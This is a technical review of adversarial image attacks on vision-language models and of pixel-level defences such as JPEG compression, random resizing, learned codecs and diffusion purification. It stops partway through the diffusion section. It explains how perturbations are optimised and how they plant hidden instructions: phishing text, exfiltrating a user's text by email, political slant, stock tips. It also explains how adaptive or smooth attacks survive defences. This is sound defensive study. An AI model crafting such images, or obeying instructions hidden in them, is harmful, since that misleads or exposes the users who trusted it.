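# Purifying and screening adversarially perturbed images before an AI assistant reads them

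## Perturbed images and the places a defence can act

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Assistants built on VLMs answer questions about photographs, charts and screenshots, and the images often come from strangers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to alter the model's output. The picture looks the same, or nearly the same, to a person. The technique is older than VLMs. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* dates it to 2014, when researchers got an image classifier to label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich" by changing their pixels imperceptibly. An attack on a classifier can only swap one label for another, but the same method can make a VLM produce whole sentences.

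Developers can retrain a model to withstand perturbations, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* that little of that research has reached production models, and they suspect this is partly because such retraining worsens ordinary performance. Other defences leave the model unchanged and act on the image. A transformation applies a fixed or random operation, such as compression or resizing. Purification rebuilds the image with a generative model, aiming to remove the perturbation and keep the content. A detector scores the image and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

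### From web page to answer

Suppose a user finds a share-price chart on a web page and asks an assistant whether the stock is worth buying. The image goes through roughly these steps:

1. The assistant fetches the file (or the user uploads it) and decodes it into a grid of pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255.
2. Software resizes the grid to suit the model. The original Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba, resized every image to 448×448 pixels, while its successors let the input size vary, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Some other models cut a large image into fixed tiles and process each tile separately.
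3. The model divides the image into small square patches. In Google's Gemma 3, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, an 896×896 image yields a 64×64 grid of patches, 4,096 in all.
4. The image encoder turns the patches into vectors, known as embeddings. Gemma 3 averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain and projects them to the width that its language model expects.
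5. The model puts these vectors in the same context as the user's question. In Qwen 2.5 VL they sit there just like the embedding of any word, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains.
6. The language model reads the whole sequence and writes the answer.

Transformations and purifiers take pixels and return pixels, so they belong between steps 1 and 3. They can run before or after the resizing, and the order matters because resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and the attacker's changes have to survive it. A detector leaves the image as it is. It can examine the pixels or the vectors from step 4, and the system around it then decides whether to block the image, warn the user or carry on. A transformation therefore alters every harmless image a little, whereas a detector has no effect on most harmless images but may cause one to be blocked when it raises a false alarm.

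Step 5 makes the attack flexible. Developers sometimes steer a language model with a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that they tune numerically and place next to the text. An outsider normally can't insert vectors into somebody else's assistant, but can supply pixels that the encoder turns into vectors. Zhang and colleagues treat the perturbed image as a soft prompt in this sense.

### Computing the perturbation

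Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation, $p_i$ a set of questions that a user might ask, $y_i$ the answers that the attacker wants, and $f$ the model. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(p_i,\,x+\delta),\;y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives high probability to each successive word of the target answer. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change, called the budget. Papers write budgets as fractions because programs usually rescale colour values from 0–255 to 0–1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. But all of the roughly 2.4 million values in an 896×896 image can change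 at once.

The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. For a chosen target its update rule is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L})\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction that raises the loss for each colour value. The attacker takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, and $\Pi$ clips any value outside the budget or the valid range. Mądry and colleagues use a plus sign instead of the minus because their attacker is untargeted and wants to increase the loss on the correct answer.

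In a small worked example from NVIDIA, PaliGemma 2 is given an image of a red traffic light and the prompt "should I stop or go?" After 4 steps of optimisation, the model's raw score was 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go". After 8 steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure with a different target made the model answer "eject", a word that the designers of a traffic system may not have planned for.

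The perturbation budget an attacker needs depends on the goal. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest figures. The researchers attacked LLaVA, an open VLM, with images optimised over 52,000 generic instructions so that the effect would not depend on what the user typed. They rounded the finished pixels to whole numbers, as an ordinary image file requires. One image was meant to make the model reply with a fixed phishing sentence whatever the request. On 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation, it succeeded 99% of the time at 8/255, 94% at 4/255 and 0% at 2/255. A second image, meant to make the model wrap the user's private text in a command to email it to the attacker, succeeded 73% of the time at 8/255. A third, meant to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, succeeded 5% of the time at 8/255 and 40% at 32/255.

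An attacker may also control only part of what the assistant sees, such as a banner advertisement in a screenshot. Bailey and colleagues modelled this by letting only the pixels inside a square patch vary freely. A patch in a fixed position needed to cover 7% of the image to reach 95% success on the phishing sentence, while a patch that had to work in any position needed about half the image.

### The running example: self-interpreting images

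When an attack forces one fixed sentence, the user notices. Someone who asks about a chart and gets an unrelated advertisement will suspect the image or the assistant. Zhang and colleagues attempt a harder attack, in which the answer must respond correctly to the user's question about the image and also have a property the attacker chooses, such as a positive or negative tone, a political slant, another language, a promotional line, or a link. They call the hidden instruction a meta-instruction. The attacker plants the image on a web page or in a message without knowing what the user will ask.

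To build such an image, they had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each of 15 photographs and answer them in the desired way. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs as optimisation targets and kept the rest for testing. They then ran PGD for 2,000 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 32/255, which took about three and a half hours per image on one GPU for MiniGPT-4, an open VLM. The table gives the share of MiniGPT-4's answers that had the intended property, with no defence in place. In the middle column, the image is clean and the prompt openly asks for the property, which this attacker cannot do.

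| Intended property | Clean image | Clean image with explicit text instruction | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% | 61% | 44% |
| Negative tone | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| Neutral tone | 66% | 78% | 70% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| French | 0% | 77% | 79% |
| Formal | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Informal | 1% | 60% | 18% |
| Republican slant | 0% | 22% | 45% |
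| Democratic slant | 0% | 15% | 38% |
| Promotional line | 0% | 36% | 51% |
| Attacker's link | 0% | 11% | 22% |

The clean-image column matters as much as the last one, because MiniGPT-4 writes formal English even without an attack. The rows for English and formal prose are therefore almost no evidence of control, while those for Spanish and French are the clearest. In seven of the twelve rows the perturbation beats the explicit instruction, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that it recovers abilities of the underlying language model that later training had suppressed. But the perturbation also wins partly because MiniGPT-4 follows instructions badly. When the prompt asked for a link, it appended one in only 11% of answers. The attack would probably compare less favourably with explicit instructions on a model that followed them better.

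ChatGPT, acting as judge, rated 96% of MiniGPT-4's answers to the perturbed images as relevant to the original picture, compared with 98% for clean images. It rated none as relevant for images made with an earlier jailbreaking method at the same budget.

If this were the only evidence, my main reservation would be the perturbation budget, because 32/255 is four times the 8/255 common elsewhere. At 16/255, the positive-tone rate fell to 26%. The clean rate for positive tone is 18% in one of the paper's tables and 8% in another, so the gain at that budget is between 8 and 18 percentage points.

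*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) presents an attack that does better in this respect. It limits the perturbation to 8/255 and was tested on three recent open models, including Qwen3-VL. In one example, a user uploads a photograph of a landmark, asks where it is and gets a correct reply. Many turns later, the user asks which stock to buy, and the model recommends GameStop. The attack optimises the image to produce both the correct first reply and the planted later one, over conversations of varying length. These conversations had at most 8 turns during optimisation, but some images still worked after 27. The attack had some success on every model and every target, though Qwen3-VL generally resisted it better than its predecessor did.

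### Injection and jailbreaking

All of these cases except the jailbreak images are forms of indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant reads hostile instructions in third-party content for an unsuspecting user, who is the victim. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and submits the image to get material that the model would otherwise refuse to produce.

What a defence has to do depends on whether the user is the attacker or the victim. A jailbreaker does not care whether the answer fits the image, and has little need to limit the changes to its pixels, because the image does not have to look innocent to anyone else. Refusing to answer is therefore a successful defence against a jailbreak. A user with a poisoned chart has asked a legitimate question that a refusal would leave unanswered, so the defence should ideally return the answer that the clean chart would have produced.

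Defence papers nevertheless tend to test jailbreaks, or plain degradation, where the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) is typical. It measures captions, question answering and toxic output under attack, but not injection. Attack papers are spread more evenly across goals. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works, of which 20 aimed at wrong outputs, 21 at safety rules and 14 at control of the model's behaviour. The lack of injection tests matters because a self-interpreting image is designed to leave the description of the picture largely correct, so better caption scores don't show whether a defence has removed a political slant.

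### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can inspect the model's weights and compute gradients through it. Once a defence stands in front of the model, it also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence:

- A grey-box attack has access to the model's gradients but no knowledge of the defence.
- An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, for instance by including the transformation in the optimisation.
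- A transfer attack uses an image computed on one model against another that the attacker cannot inspect.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Malik and colleagues call an attacker "black-box" if it has the weights and gradients but does not know the operations applied at inference, which is the grey-box case. Schlarmann and Hein call it "gray-box" to optimise an image on the public Qwen3-VL and use it on fine-tuned descendants, which is a transfer attack.

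Transfer seems to depend on how closely related the models are and how precise the attack's goal is. Schlarmann and Hein's images worked about as well on the original model's descendants as on the original. Bailey and colleagues' phishing image had a 0% success rate when they moved it from LLaVA to BLIP-2, an unrelated VLM, and optimising it on two models at once did not help with a third. Changing the tone of an answer is a less precise goal than producing an exact sentence. Zhang and colleagues raised LLaVA's rate of positive answers from 13% to 47% with images computed on MiniGPT-4, after picking the best of ten saved versions.

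### Measures, and the trouble with scoring text

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Performance on unperturbed images with the defence switched on |
| Robust accuracy | Performance on attacked images with the defence switched on |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met |
| Detection rate | Share of malicious images that a detector flags |
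| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless images that a detector flags |
| AUROC | Probability that a detector scores a random malicious image above a random harmless one; 50% is chance |

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. A product has to use one threshold, so a high AUROC alone does not show how many harmless images the detector would flag.

These numbers are easy to compute for a classifier, because each picture has a correct label and the output either matches it or does not. They are harder to compute for a VLM, which can describe the same chart correctly in many ways. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that free-form output has made attacks and defences harder to evaluate for language models than they were in the older classifier problems, which the field had not solved.

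Researchers score text in several ways, and each has a different weakness. Bailey and colleagues required an exact match with the phishing sentence. This test is strict and reproducible, but a defence that garbled one character of the output would count as a complete success. Schlarmann and Hein searched for keywords and required that none appear before the trigger question. Four participants agreed with the keyword results every time, but they saw only conversations that the keyword search had already marked as successful, so the check could not reveal missed attacks. Zhang and colleagues scored tone with a sentiment classifier trained on tweets, which are not much like answers about photographs.

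They asked ChatGPT to judge political slant. Language models are now commonly used as judges, but Rando and colleagues point out that they fall short of human judgement and that attackers can fool them. Rando and colleagues add that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

The baseline for judging a defence is also not zero. MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers to 18% of questions about clean images, so a perfect defence would bring the attack's 44% down to about 18%, and one that brought it to zero would be changing answers the attack hadn't affected. Clean accuracy can mislead too, because a test set of captions or multiple-choice questions covers a small part of what people ask an assistant. A defence that blurs images may pass the whole test and still make the axis labels on a user's chart unreadable.

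## JPEG compression, noise and random resizing

Transformations are the simplest defence to add to an assistant. They need no training and no access to the model, and ordinary image libraries already contain most of them. They all rely on the attacker's changes being more fragile than the picture. JPEG compression is the best-known example, and its arithmetic shows fairly precisely when this condition holds.

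### How JPEG removes a small change

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail coarsely. An encoder works as follows:

1. It replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value and two colour-difference values. Brightness is a weighted average, $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$. Many encoders then average the colour-difference values over squares of 2×2 pixels, so the finest changes of colour disappear at this point.
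2. It cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels.
3. It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. This is the discrete cosine transform. With $s(x,y)$ as the brightness at position $(x,y)$ in the block, the amount of pattern $(u,v)$ is
$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,c_u c_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$
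where $c_0=1/\sqrt2$ and every other $c$ is 1.
4. It divides each of the 64 coefficients by its own step size, taken from a quantisation table, and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.

The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same step sizes and reverses the transform. Almost all of the damage happens in step 4, because the decoder can only return multiples of the step size. Step sizes are small for slow waves, which people see well, and large for fast ones. The "quality" setting in common software scales an example table of step sizes from the JPEG standard. Quality 50 uses the table unchanged, and higher settings make the step sizes smaller.

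An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can change each pixel's brightness by at most 4 levels. The cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, so the squared changes to a block's 64 coefficients add up to at most 64 × 4² = 1,024, and no single coefficient can change by more than √1,024 = 32. Only a uniform shift of the whole block reaches that limit. The maximum for other patterns is a little lower.

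| Coefficient | Largest shift from 4 levels per pixel | Step at quality 50 | Step at quality 75 | Step at quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block average | 32 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Slowest horizontal wave | 29 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Fastest wave in both directions | 26 | 99 | 50 | 20 |

In a smooth part of a photograph, the coefficient for the fastest wave is close to zero. Suppose it is 3, and the attacker uses the block's whole budget to raise it to 29. At quality 50, the encoder divides 29 by 99, gets 0.29 and rounds to 0. The clean value would also round to 0, so the change is removed. At quality 90, the encoder divides 29 by 20, gets 1.45 and rounds to 1, which the decoder turns back into 20. The clean value would still have become 0, so most of the change survives.

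At quality 75, compression enlarges the change. The encoder computes 29/50 = 0.58 and rounds up to 1, which the decoder converts to 50, so a change of 26 becomes a change of 50. Rounding erases changes that don't cross a rounding boundary and enlarges those that do. Text and chart lines have large high-frequency coefficients, and some of these are close enough to a boundary that a much smaller change can move them across it.

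JPEG does little against a smooth perturbation at any setting, because even at quality 50 the attacker can move the block average by two full quantization steps.

These ceilings assume that the attacker concentrates on one coefficient. If the brightness changes instead go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and a typical coefficient moves by about 4 rather than 32. Quality 90 then removes most of the fast part but lets much of the slow part through. The typical shift grows in proportion to the budget, though. At 16/255 it is about 16, which is more than half the coarsest brightness step in the quality-90 table (24), so little would round away.

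### Cruder operations, and random ones

Bit-depth reduction applies the rounding directly to the pixels. With 3 bits per colour value, only 8 levels remain, about 36 apart. A value of 120 becomes 109, and so does anything up to 127. At 128 it jumps to 146. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can get from 120 to 128, so here too a few changes come out larger than they went in. With 4 bits the levels are 17 apart, and that attacker can push every value over a boundary except the 16 that sit exactly on a level. (A family of detectors known as feature squeezing uses the same operation for comparison instead of cleaning.)

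Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. If a perturbation randomly shifts each of nine pixels up or down by 8 levels, averaging them leaves a typical change of under 3 levels. A perturbation that varies slowly across the image remains almost unchanged, as it does under JPEG compression. Blurring also fades thin lines in the picture.

Gaussian noise, by contrast, adds a random number to every colour value, so the whole perturbation is still present afterwards. The defender hopes that the perturbation was so finely tuned that random disturbance stops it from working, but this is not guaranteed.

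Random resizing with padding, which Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2018, aims at alignment. An attacker computes each pixel's change for one exact position relative to the patches that the image encoder cuts out. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, describe the version they tested. The software picks a random side length between 299 and 331 pixels, resizes the image to a square of that size, places it on a black canvas of 331×331 and resizes the result to whatever the model expects. If every position on the canvas is possible, there are 12,529 combinations. Each one blends neighbouring pixels slightly differently and shifts them against the patch grid. The attacker can't know in advance which combination will come up, although an attacker who knows about the defence can optimise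 over many of them. (Resizing also creates an opening of its own, for images that are designed to change their content when software shrinks them.)

### The early claims

These defences come from work on image classifiers. In 2016, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy found that JPEG compression often restored the correct label when the perturbation was small, but not when it was larger. Guo and colleagues then argued that JPEG and other input transformations were an effective defence. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes how JPEG and many other preprocessing defences later failed against attacks designed for them. In 2017, Shin and Song replaced JPEG's rounding, which blocks gradients, with a smooth approximation. This let an attacker optimise through the compression step, and the defence failed entirely.

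These transformations have protected classifiers well against attackers who don't know about them, but poorly against attackers who do. The VLM tests below mostly involve attackers who don't know, so their results are an upper estimate of how well the defence works. They are still useful, because someone who plants a poisoned chart on a web page may not know how every assistant processes the images it fetches.

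### Self-interpreting images

Zhang and colleagues repeated their tone experiments with three defences in front of MiniGPT-4. They used images with a perturbation budget of 32/255, computed without accounting for any defence. One of the defences, DiffPure, is a purifier based on a diffusion model, which the next section explains.

| Image and defence | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
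| Clean image, no defence | 18% | 16% | 66% |
| Perturbed image, no defence | 44% | 33% | 70% |
| Perturbed image, JPEG | 23% | 10% | 63% |
| Perturbed image, Gaussian noise | 66% | 32% | 64% |
| Perturbed image, DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 72% |

JPEG compression worked well, removing 21 of the 26 percentage points that the attack had added to the share of positive answers. The negative rate fell below its clean level. The neutral column is not very informative because two thirds of the answers are neutral anyway.

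Zhang and colleagues write that the results for Gaussian noise and DiffPure are similar, and that all three defences block the attack. Their figures for noise contradict this. With noise added, 66% of the answers were positive, compared with 44% with no defence. The 66% may be an error in the table, because it is also the clean rate for neutral answers. But the negative rate was nearly the same with noise (32%) as without it (33%), so on this evidence noise did nothing against the attack.

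The paper does not give the JPEG compression quality, and the worked example above shows how much depends on it. Its table also has no rows for clean images passed through a defence. Both gaps limit what we can conclude from the JPEG row. Compression itself may make MiniGPT-4 sound a little less negative, which would explain why the JPEG figure of 10% is lower than the 16% for clean images. Noise may make it sound more positive about any picture.

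JPEG's success is somewhat surprising at this budget, because a perturbation of 32 levels could in principle push coefficients over the rounding boundary at any ordinary quality setting, even those of the highest-frequency waves at quality 50. Much of the perturbation presumably did survive, but a meta-instruction depends on many small changes acting together, and JPEG seems to have disturbed enough of them to make it fail.

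### One perturbation for every image

An attack that only needs to make the answer wrong is harder to stop. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, computed a single perturbation that they could add to any picture. They looked for the part of the image encoder whose disturbance most affected the language model, and chose the encoder's middle layers. There they targeted the "value" vectors, which carry content between image patches. They optimised the perturbation on 200,000 photographs, with a limit of 16/255, to move these vectors as far as possible from their clean state. The optimisation did not use the language model.

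They then asked five VLMs for one-sentence captions of 5,000 other photographs, with and without JPEG compression at quality 90. An attack counted as successful if the new caption's similarity to the original caption scored below 0.7. Captions vary even without an attack, so the first column shows how often two captions of the same clean image also scored below 0.7.

| Model | Clean image | Perturbed | Perturbed, then JPEG at quality 90 |
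|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9% | 95% | 49% |
| LLaVA | 8% | 97% | 52% |
| InstructBLIP | 7% | 99% | 89% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35% | 98% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 99% | 94% |

Compression helped the two LLaVA models a good deal but barely helped the other three. Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the five, gained the least. The pattern was the same when the models had to name the main object instead of writing a caption. LLaVA-1.5 went from 96% to 49%, and Qwen2.5-VL went from 96% to 89%.

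This roughly matches the arithmetic, which predicts that a perturbation using a 16-level budget will mostly survive JPEG compression at quality 90. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the LLaVA models recovered as much as they did. Finding out would require examining the frequencies in each perturbation.

Kim and colleagues also tested weaker attacks for comparison, and compression occasionally made the results worse. One attack, which pushed the encoder's final output away from its clean value, changed 43% of InstructBLIP's captions before compression and 48% after it. One possible cause is that JPEG enlarges changes at rounding boundaries. Another is that JPEG alters some captions even without an attack. The figures for clean images don't settle the question, because they are identical in the tables with and without compression and so presumably come from uncompressed images.

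Quality 90 is mild compression, and most people could not tell the compressed image from the original. A defender could use a lower quality. These results show that light compression is not enough at 16/255, but they do not show how strong the compression would have to be.

### Injection with and without each defence

Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed test of transformations against prompt injection. Their attack makes the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. In one experiment, the user shows a photograph and asks "Any cutlery items visible in the image?" The perturbed image makes the model respond as if it had been asked "What is the animal in the picture?" about a picture of a sheep. Unlike the creator of a self-interpreting image, the attacker has to know the user's question in advance.

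Most earlier attacks of this kind steer either the encoder's output or the final answer. Yang and colleagues also steer the middle layers of the language model, where the model combines information from the image and the question. To find these layers, they trained small classifiers to recognise dog breeds from each layer's internal state, then changed the question and checked at which layers the classifiers' accuracy dropped. In one version of MiniGPT-4, this test pointed to layers 12 to 14. The optimisation moves the state of these layers towards the one that the attacker's own question and image would produce, and also raises the probability of the attacker's answer.

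The perturbation budget was 16/255. At each step, the attack averaged its loss over six views of the image: the original and versions that were scaled, rotated, brightened or darkened, blurred, or noisy. Yang and colleagues included these views so that the images would still work as attacks after ordinary handling. The attacker is therefore partly prepared for resizing and rotation but unprepared for JPEG compression, which none of the views included.

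Three of the five defences tested are image transformations: random resizing with padding, rotation by a random angle of up to 15 degrees, and JPEG compression at quality 75. The other two query the model several times. SmoothVLM makes five copies of the image, blacks out a random 20% of the pixels in each, and takes a majority vote over the answers. DPS asks the model about three cropped versions of the image, then includes those answers as hints when asking about the full image.

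The next table shows the attack success rate for perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 with a Llama 2 language model. Each figure is this report's own average of the published results for that model and four others to which the images transferred: a second MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA. COCO and ImageNet contain photographs, and TextVQA contains pictures with writing in them.

| Defence | COCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
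|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| Random resizing with padding | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| Random rotation | 17% | 29% | 24% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| SmoothVLM | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| DPS | 29% | 39% | 25% |

In tests by Yang and colleagues on COCO, a random resize cut the attack's average success rate from 94% to 16%, even though the attack was optimised on scaled images. Their conclusion that resizing and rotation provide "only limited protection" understates their results. JPEG compression protected better than either, but perhaps only because the attack was not optimised on compressed images. Including compression in the optimisation could reverse the order.

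The averages don't show that DPS was much less effective on the model the attacker had used for the optimisation. With DPS, attacks on that model still succeeded 53% of the time on COCO and 72% on ImageNet, compared with 0% and 7% on BLIP-2. The effects of the transformations varied less between models. JPEG compression cut the success rate on the model used for the optimisation from 100% to 13% on COCO, 17% on ImageNet and 21% on TextVQA.

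Attacks computed on other models gave similar results for photographs, but the defenses worked less well on pictures containing text. When Yang and colleagues computed the perturbation on InstructBLIP and attacked the same model, JPEG reduced the success rate from 100% to 4% on COCO, but only to 33% on TextVQA. On TextVQA, random resizing left the success rate at 34% and rotation left it at 38%. An assistant that reads charts and screenshots will process many images containing text. Some of the difference could come from the attack's target, because the target for TextVQA was "the object in the picture" (a phone), and a model might mention a phone without any attack. The results have no row for clean images, so they can't rule this out.

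The samples also look smaller than the 500 images per dataset mentioned in the set-up. Many of the COCO rates, such as 0.98% and 4.90%, are multiples of 1/102, and the rates for the other datasets fit samples of similar size. With about 100 images, a five-point difference between two defences means very little, but the drop from 94% to 9% is far too large to be chance.

A more serious limitation is that the success rate only measures whether the model produced the attacker's answer, not whether it went back to answering the user's question correctly. A majority vote over five images full of black dots could keep the sheep out of the answer and still get the cutlery wrong. The defence tables don't report how often the model answered correctly, or any results for harmless images.

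The injection and universal perturbation results suggest that transformations are better at stopping an attacker from getting a specific output than at restoring a correct description. An attack needs much less precision to make a model answer wrongly than to make it give one particular answer. The comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues used milder compression, and none of these studies tested both kinds of attack at the same set of quality levels.

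### Attacks that already favour coarse patterns

JPEG compression and blurring mostly affect high-frequency detail, so they are less effective against smoother perturbations. Attackers have reasons unrelated to JPEG to make perturbations smoother. Yang and colleagues penalized high frequencies partly to make the perturbation less visible and partly because high-frequency noise tends to fit the quirks of one model's preprocessing, which hurts transfer to other models.

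Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. Their transfer attack alters an image so that several public encoders represent it similarly to a chosen target image. It starts with the target reduced to 56×56 pixels, then moves to 112×112 and 224×224. They argue that starting at full resolution gets the optimisation stuck on details that matter to only one model. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) average over all patches of the image when they compare it with their targets, so that the match does not depend on exact patch positions. They report that their attack stays effective under preprocessing and purification.

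Attacks on a commercial assistant have to rely on transfer because its weights are not public. If coarse patterns transfer better, JPEG may have the least effect on the attacks most relevant to such an assistant. This is a conjecture, and the drop from 94% to 9% in the COCO experiment happened despite the frequency penalty.

### Compression that invents plausible detail

Low-quality JPEG files show blocks and smears that are rare in a model's training images. Learned compression replaces JPEG's fixed procedure with neural networks. An encoder reduces the image to a small amount of data, and a decoder rebuilds it. Räber and colleagues tested whether such codecs make better defences and found that the answer depends on what they call realism.

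They distinguish it from distortion, which is the average distance between each original image and its reconstruction. Realism compares whole collections. If $p_X$ is the distribution of natural images and $p_{\hat X}$ that of reconstructions, realism is

$$\mathcal{R}=-d(p_{\hat X},p_X),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. Training minimises a weighted sum, $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}}+\lambda\mathcal{D}-\beta\mathcal{R}$, of file size, distortion $\mathcal{D}$ and lack of realism. A codec with a low $\beta$ renders a distant tree as a green smudge, because a smudge is a safe guess for every leaf. One with a high $\beta$ paints leaves. They are not the leaves in the original, but they look right.

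Some codecs let the user adjust realism within one network, which allows a fairly direct test of its effect. Räber and colleagues put several codecs in front of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and attacked with a budget of 8/255 and 10 optimisation steps. The table gives the share of images that ResNet-50 still classified correctly. In the third column, the attacker has the classifier's gradients but doesn't know about the codec, a case Räber and colleagues call "black-box". The last column gives results for the strongest attack they tried that took the codec into account.

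| Codec | Clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of codec | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, low-realism setting | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high-realism setting | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |
| MRIC, low-realism setting | 52.8% | 49.4% | 12.2% |
| MRIC, high-realism setting | 63.1% | 57.4% | 21.1% |

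Plain JPEG works best when the attacker doesn't know about the defense, but it is useless against an attacker who does. Against that attacker, the two adjustable codecs do best at their high-realism settings. Part of the advantage of these settings comes from their higher clean accuracy. But CRDR kept about a third of its clean accuracy under attack at the high setting and less than a fifth at the low setting, so higher clean accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

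Räber and colleagues give two reasons why realistic reconstructions make attacks harder. The reconstructions stay within the range of images that the classifier learned from, so compression doesn't introduce new weaknesses, and the detail invented by the decoder covers up what remains of the perturbation. A successful perturbation must survive compression and still have an effect after the decoder adds this detail.

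The obvious alternative explanation is gradient masking, in which a defence only spoils the gradients that the attack relies on and fails once the attacker gets usable ones from elsewhere. The Hyperprior codec is a clear example. The classifier it protected kept 78% accuracy through 400 attack steps, even at 16/255. Räber and colleagues then replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers and the attack did about equally well, so the true gradient had been no more useful than noise. When they took gradients from a second network that imitated the codec, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 1%.

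Attacks on CRDR, by contrast, were usually strongest or close to it when they used its true gradients. Larger budgets brought its accuracy near zero, which would not have happened if those gradients were useless. Räber and colleagues also measured how jagged the attacker's loss is around a successful attack. The standard deviation was 0.05 for the bare classifier, 0.33 with CRDR at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. So the codec masks gradients to some extent, but raising its realism doesn't increase the masking.

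CRDR makes classifiers harder to attack, but not robust. When the attack ran for 400 steps instead of 10, accuracy behind high-realism CRDR fell to 19% at 4/255 and 6% at 8/255. At the low-realism setting, it was 8% and 2%. The codec also lowered the accuracy of all 11 classifiers that had already been trained to resist perturbations. Earlier work by the same group had shown promising results from running a codec several times in a row, but most of that gain turned out to be gradient masking.

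Speed is a real attraction. CRDR processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, compared with more than an hour for one of the diffusion purifiers.

These results concern classifiers and untargeted attacks, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to a VLM that answers questions about a chart. A decoder that invents leaves does no harm when the task is to recognise a tree, but one that fills in a plausible digit where the original was blurred could change the answer even without an attacker. Attacks on the realistic codecs altered such invented details, and the reconstructed images still looked natural to a person.

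## Purification with diffusion models

Like the learned codecs above, a diffusion purifier rebuilds the image. It adds random noise to the image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Many image generators run on diffusion models, so a defender can download a good one and put it in front of a VLM without changing the VLM.

### How a diffusion model works

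A diffusion model connects pictures and pure noise by a gradual path. Time $t$ runs from 0 (the picture) to 1 (noise). Software first rescales the colour values from 0–255 to the range from −1 to 1. The noisy image at time $t$ is then

$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a separate random number for every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades as the noise grows. A schedule $\beta(t)$ sets the pace:

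$$\alpha(t)=\exp\Big(-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds\Big),\qquad \beta(t)=0.1+19.9\,t .$$

With these common values, less than 1% of the picture's contrast is left at $t=1$.

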